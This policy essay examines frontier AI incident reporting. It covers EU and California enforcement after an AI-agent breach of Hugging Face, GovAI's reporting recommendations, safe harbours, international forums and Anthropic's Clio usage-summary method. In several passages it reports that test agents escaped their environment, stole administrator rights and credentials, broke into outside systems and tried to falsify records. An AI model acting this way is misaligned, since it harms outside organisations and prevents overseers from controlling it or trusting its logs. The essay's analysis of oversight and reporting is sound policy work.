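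After the Hugging Face breach was reported, the EU's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office gained its enforcement powers in August and can now seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Experts dispute how far those powers reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

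California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to start his investigation without a report from OpenAI. He announced the investigation in early September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the breach (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). Fourteen weeks before the lawsuit, the state had told legislators that OpenAI had not been obliged to report anything.

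Few people now defend SB 53's threshold as it stands. After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

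### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on state and EU reporting rules. Kara begins by observing that the public learned of recent incidents through company disclosures, breached firms, government evaluators and independent researchers, not through the reporting laws. The brief contains seven recommendations.

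| Recommendation | Gap in the present rules |
|---|---|
| 1. Make near misses reportable | Most of the legal definitions apply only after harm |
| 2. Cover training, tests and internal use | The recent escapes happened inside companies, often with unreleased models |
| 3. Require independent investigation of serious events | OpenAI invited its own investigators and limited what they could examine |
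| 4. Make agents easier to trace to their developers | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 5. Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators depend on whatever records a company happens to have |
| 6. Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | A frank report can become evidence against the company |
| 7. Require repair plans, check them and spread the lessons | The EU does not make developers routinely share lessons, and California does not ask for a repair plan |

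The first two would have made the most difference in July. OpenAI found the agents' theft of administrator rights on 5 July. If it had been required to report the theft as a near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, nine days after the break-in.

Officials probably could not have done much with three days' notice. But to write the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to ask other teams what they had seen. Collecting those facts in one place might have led a senior person to stop the test.

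The fifth recommendation would cost little and is already needed. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that on 3 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general sent the company a letter asking it to preserve all its records of the breach. Companies should know which logs to keep before they receive such a letter. Because agents had tried to falsify records, the rule should also require at least one copy that agents cannot change.

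Tracing agents is harder, because an agent breaking in with stolen keys may not identify itself. Developers could instead log all traffic leaving their systems and answer promptly when a victim asks whether a particular connection was theirs. OpenAI could have used such a log on 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face about the intrusion.

### Near misses

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file the reports, disagrees with Kara and would keep near-miss reporting voluntary. It fears a flood of reports and less sharing, and expects that companies would interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody could compare their reports. It wants deadlines that leave time for proper analysis, and warns that an agency able to receive reports may still be unable to act on them.

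Kara's argument is based on what the present rules missed. A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster, so a regulator that hears only about disasters learns of it too late to prevent the harm.

The volume of reports could be large. Dempsey cites one account that puts the recent cases of misaligned behaviour in the tens of thousands. If developers reported 30,000 near misses a year and an analyst spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. NASA's aviation system, at its recent rate, receives 30,000 reports in under four months. Most of the AI reports would probably describe a few recurring behaviours, which companies could report as totals. Handling the volume is therefore mainly a matter of staffing, although the Forum is right that an emergency-services office would also need people who understand AI agents.

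Developers can settle the argument about deadlines fairly simply by sending a short notice first and the analysis later. After an agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation, Fischer and Presta report.

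The Forum's strongest argument, that mandatory reporting would deter developers from sharing warnings voluntarily, is also the hardest to check. To measure how well voluntary sharing works now, an independent auditor could take a random sample of near misses from several developers' internal logs and count how many had reached another developer or an authority within a month. A legal duty would add little if the share were 80%, while a share of 5% would mean the voluntary channels had failed. To test for deterrence, a regulator could require developers to report one type of near miss, such as escapes from a test environment, and keep reporting of jailbreaks voluntary. If the Forum's members then exchanged fewer warnings about escapes but just as many about jailbreaks, that would support the Forum's argument.

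For now the public evidence favours Kara. OpenAI is not publicly known to have warned the Forum's other members about its agents before the July break-in, and outsiders uncovered the RubyGems case. But this evidence is biased, because a near miss that companies quietly shared and fixed would leave no public trace.

Both sides could probably accept a duty that covers a few precisely described events. The definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. That is reasonable for research but too open-ended for a compliance department. A law could instead list events such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, using credentials it was not given, or altering its own logs. Staff can recognise these without estimating how much harm might have followed.

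Most such events could go into a quarterly table. California's largest developers already send Cal OES a confidential summary every three months, so this would add a page to an existing document. An event that is still under way or affects an outsider should require a notice within 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena favour a similar balance, with light reporting for a wide range of events and heavier demands for a few.

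### Writing a safe harbour

More reports would also give courts more evidence against the companies that wrote them, and existing protections are limited. The EU's assurance about wrongdoing does not stop a court from considering a report's contents, and California's confidentiality rule keeps reports from the press but not necessarily from the attorney general. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining, to be returned in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give a company something to lose if it joined for the legal protection and then reported nothing useful.

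A safe harbour could limit fines as well as shield a company's candid analysis of its own mistakes in civil cases. If a developer reported an event within 72 hours of discovering it, and before an outsider raised it, the regulator would not fine the developer for that event unless the developer had acted recklessly. Aviation has a similar rule for pilots who report promptly.

The exceptions matter at least as much. A safe harbour should not cover:

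- the underlying facts, including logs, transcripts and the times at which staff learned of the problem
- compensation for people or companies that the agent harmed
- crimes, or false statements in the report
- court orders to stop a dangerous activity
- a later incident with the same cause, if the company has not carried out the repairs it promised

The last exception could discourage companies from reporting a fault they don't yet know how to fix. The regulator could avoid this by accepting a temporary measure, such as suspending the test, as the promised repair. Under that rule, OpenAI could have safely reported the stolen administrator rights in early July. If it had then restarted the tests without adequate repairs, as it did on 7 July, the protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

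Victims may still object to shielding the analysis, because reconstructing a company's mistakes from logs is expensive and a small firm might give up. The parties to existing cases already disagree about who is responsible. One civil suit over the breach asserts that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and asks a court to stop the agents hacking again, while OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

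Prosecutors have a further reason to worry about a broad safe harbour, which could take away the laws that the states are most likely to be able to use. The main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta explain that this is hard to prove when an agent acted without instructions. Consumer-protection and data-privacy laws are therefore more useful to the states. The 15 attorneys general cited both in their August letter, and Alabama's attorney general followed it with a subpoena.

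They would also object to any rule that excluded evidence found with the help of a report. Suppose a company reports that an agent stole passwords, and a prosecutor then obtains the server logs. Under such a rule, the company could demand proof that the prosecutor would have found the logs anyway. A company could then file a long report about everything that had gone wrong and dispute every document obtained later. The protection should therefore cover only the text of the analysis.

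Kara's proposal for a pilot is therefore sensible. The pilot should begin with near misses that affected nobody outside the company. A regulator could run it for two years and have an auditor compare the reports with the companies' logs. If companies still left out most of their near misses, or wrote analyses too vague for an engineer to use, there would be little reason to extend the protection to incidents with victims.

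## Companies in international AI forums

Laws like California's and the EU's cover only developers under their jurisdiction. Most governments have neither such a law nor an institute that can test a model before its release, so they depend heavily on what companies volunteer. Since 2023, governments have used a series of international AI summits to ask companies for more.

### From safety policies to usage data

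Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine practices that companies could choose to cover in these policies, including sharing information about security incidents and monitoring misuse.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names them. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 developers that had published a policy by December 2025, ten months after the French summit. The list includes only ten of the original 16, leaving out IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral,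 Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute.

The published policies mostly describe what companies intend to do. For instance, eight of the 12 set conditions for halting a model's development. Outsiders can use the policies to hold a company to its commitments, but not to find out how often its safeguards have failed.

The summits' subject also broadened in the two and a half years after Bletchley, where the conversation had been about existential risk (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In New Delhi in February 2026, companies promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. They were now offering evidence from real use, but not about the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley.

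### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 group of large democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. It then asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to monitor how companies applied the code. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire with 39 questions. The OECD publishes the answers in full without verifying them, and tells companies to leave out anything confidential.

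The OECD lists 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026, up to late November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Google appears to have as well. Amazon reported only in 2025 and Cohere only in 2026. Meta, Mistral and xAI are in neither list, and the eligibility rules exclude Chinese developers.

Much of the growth came from organisations that use AI or build on other companies' models, a group the OECD had aimed to attract. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, up from none the year before, including one from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. A Korean preparatory school has reported twice. According to IT-Online, more than 50 companies had pledged to take part by the time the OECD revised the questionnaire in May 2026, so a good number had yet to report by November.

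For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and often did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on the company's models, so readers could seldom compare the reports directly.

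The reports also varied greatly in length. Bogen and colleagues count 60 pages from Microsoft, 30 from OpenAI, 28 from Google and ten from Anthropic. Length is a poor measure of candour, because Anthropic (2025) answered the opening questions by referring readers to its Transparency Hub, which may contain more than a long report would. But a company can change its website at any time, so readers who want to compare this year's answer with last year's may find that the earlier one is gone.

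The answers are vague partly because of how the questions are worded. The table lists four questions from the 2025 version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, with a more precise alternative to each.

| What the OECD asked, in short | What would draw out more |
|---|---|
| Do you use incident reports, including other organisations', to identify risks? (yes or no) | Which report last led you to change a safeguard? |
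| When and how do you test in secure environments? | Which outside services can a model reach during a test? |
| How often do you review security measures? | When did an outsider last review them, and which faults remain open? |
| Do you share information about incidents publicly? | How many incidents did you have, and how long did you take to detect each one and tell those affected? |

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered "yes" to the question about incident reports. On secure testing, it said that its environments met high security standards and had restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents escaped from a test through the service that supplied their software. The 2025 answer may have been accurate at the time, but no reader could have used it to spot the weakness. A list of the services that a model could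 reach might have prompted someone to ask about the one the agents used.

Several participants found that the reporting exercise clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff, according to the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*. Better internal communication is useful even if nobody outside the company reads the report, since OpenAI's trouble in July 2026 came partly from teams not combining what they knew. The G7's leaders have shown less interest in the process, which their 2026 summit texts did not mention, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

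### The New Delhi promise

On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names 11 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. They promised that by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people and businesses use their models. Governments expect them to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima questionnaire.

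*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped for binding agreements later. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, complained that none of the urgent talk in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control had reached the official outcome.

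It is too early to say whether the companies have kept their promise. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published usage studies before the summit, so new editions from them are weak evidence that it changed anything. A better test is whether signatories that had published little start publishing more. In May 2026 the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed public reporting by 13 developers, using more than 150 documents. Usage information was one of the four practices it measured, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* calls progress uneven and warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly send information to private recipients. The review appeared within three months of the summit, and signatories that have published nothing still have until Geneva to publish something.

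The signatories also need to agree on what to count. Suppose one person has 100 conversations with a chatbot about programming, and 99 other people have one conversation each about their health. Programming makes up about half of the conversations but involves only 1% of the users. Two companies with identical customers could therefore appear to serve different markets if one reports conversations and the other reports users.

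### Summarising conversations without exposing users

Anthropic has published a method for producing such figures. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system of the same name in which AI models read conversations so that staff don't have to. In one such conversation, a midwife in a small town might name her clinic and ask Claude to help her complain about unpaid overtime.

1. **Extraction.** A model reads the conversation and records a few features, such as the language and the task. It has instructions to omit private details, so its summary might be "the user wants help writing a complaint about unpaid overtime".
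2. **Grouping.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that lie close together. The midwife's request joins those of drivers and waiters.
3. **Minimum size.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Naming.** A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details, and related groups form broader ones. "Complaints about pay" might end up under "problems at work".
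5. **Checks.** A model inspects the descriptions for anything that could identify a person, and the system removes those that fail.

The minimum group size has to apply to accounts as well as conversations, because otherwise one very active user could meet it alone. Even then, it may not protect an employer. If 300 engineers at one carmaker ask about the same unreleased battery, the group passes a minimum of 100 accounts, and its title could reveal the company's plans. A developer that publishes data on business use should therefore also require each group to include several customers.

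Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio can sort clear cases, but real conversations drift between topics. Its privacy protection also relies on models to detect private information that other models missed.

The published summaries leave out a good deal, some of it deliberately. If a category must include at least 100 accounts to be published, a group of 40 people trying to grow a dangerous virus is left out or merged into "biology questions". The minimum protects the privacy of legitimate users but also conceals small groups like this one, so usage data cannot replace reports on misuse. Summaries can also miss deception. The hackers who ran a spying campaign through Claude in 2025 posed as security testers, so an accurate summary of their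 requests might well have read "help with security testing".

Clio also counts requests without tracking their results. Its summaries do not show whether the midwife sent her complaint, whether the advice was correct or whether she got her money. The original study drew on a million conversations from Anthropic's consumer service, so it left out companies that build Claude into their own products. A labour ministry that wanted to know how AI was changing a hospital would need to get that information from the hospital.

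### Geneva and Manchester

The summits and the G7 reach a limited group of countries, whereas every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Under the General Assembly resolution that founded the Dialogue in August 2025, governments and other "stakeholders", including companies, exchange lessons and good practice, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (March 2026) expected the Dialogue to determine whether the principles agreed in New Delhi would become enforceable global standards, which was a lot to expect of a forum set up for discussion.

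Companies can therefore speak at the dialogue, but they are not required to bring evidence. The resolution also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform the discussion by synthesizing existing research. The panel can use published accounts, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, but it will struggle to use information that companies have shared only with each other or a national regulator.

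A stronger role for the UN would need American support, because most frontier developers are American. Nolan reports that in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had already rejected centralised oversight of AI.

On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Companies would provide evidence about failures, which neither the New Delhi promise nor the UN dialogue requires them to do.

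The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so an agreement there could reach nearly every frontier developer. But the G20, like the Financial Stability Board, cannot compel companies to act, so each government would have to carry out the agreement at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain may therefore be in the awkward position of asking other countries for disclosures that it has not yet written into its own law.

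The negotiators could save time by adopting the EU's existing reporting template and the definitions of control incidents and near misses in the October US guidance. A developer could then send the same short notice to several governments, and the G20 could publish yearly totals that were comparable across countries. Without a shared definition, the compact would probably produce another set of general answers like those to the Hiroshima questionnaire.

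### When companies supply the evidence

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes public rules to serve its own interests. Firms can do this without lying or paying anyone, by choosing what information to supply. If developers publish detailed figures on how AI speeds up office work but very little on how often agents exceed their instructions, officials will find it much easier to write policy on office work than on agents.

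Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals. The table shows how many experts described each of the most common channels of influence.

| Channel | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
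|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The sample is small and covers one country. The figures are counts of experts who mentioned each channel, not of how often it worked, so they are more useful for identifying possible channels of influence than for measuring that influence.

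The international forums give some grounds for concern. By late 2025, fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the Hiroshima questionnaire had answered it, according to Bogen and colleagues. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to a scoring system for the reports. A company with weak practices has an obvious reason to object, but a careful company might also fear that a crude score would reward long reports.

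The New Delhi summit is only limited evidence for the experts' worry about agenda-setting. The companies' promises did leave out the dangers that Brakel listed, but India wanted a summit about development and access, and the United States did not want global oversight. Those two governments could have produced much the same result without help from industry.

Excluding companies would not solve the problem, because forums would then have to rely on journalists, victims and whatever governments with testing institutes chose to share. The Philadelphia police and Hugging Face both learned from a developer that its models were responsible. Without developers in the forums, the United States and Britain would still know a good deal, but most other countries would know less than they do now and would be writing rules based on secondhand accounts of how AI systems fail.

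### Checking what companies bring

Forums can require everyone who supplies evidence to declare their interests. Bogen and colleagues disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, which published their study, and that one of them has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Readers can then decide how far to discount the study's fairly favourable assessment of the questionnaire. The UN's scientific panel requires its members to disclose conflicts of interest. The same rule should apply to the people who run the meetings. A head of public policy at Amazon's cloud business moderated a Geneva session on AI governance in July 2025, recorded in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). The arrangement seems to have done no harm, since she was introduced by her role and one of the speakers openly criticised Microsoft.

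Disclosure helps readers judge a source but does not supply the facts the source left out. For those, a forum needs other people who saw the same events. Independent researchers uncovered OpenAI's RubyGems case, and a life insurer told the Financial Stability Board how agents had misbehaved in its tests. An organiser who invites a developer to describe an incident could invite the affected organisation to the same session. Surveys of workers and employers could show whether the most common tasks in a company's usage logs have changed anyone's job.

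Outside reviewers can also compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious use, and urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments on pausing and to replace qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones. The institute has strong views about regulation, so its grades are most useful alongside another reviewer's. Outside reviewers also cannot lower a company's grade for incidents known only inside the company.

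Checking whether companies did what they reported takes an auditor with access to their records. At the 2025 session in Geneva, Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission argued that trust depends on knowing whether measures "were put into practice and how effective they are". The OECD could start small by having an auditor check five randomly chosen answers from each frontier developer's report. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies at least state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, when, and with what result.

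An auditor could check a company's usage data without reading real conversations. They would write 10,000 artificial ones, make 400 of them about debt, include invented names and addresses in some, and have the company run them through its system. If the summary put debt at about 4% and contained none of the invented names or addresses, the forum would have a reason to trust the company's method, but it would still have to ask which conversations the company had left out.
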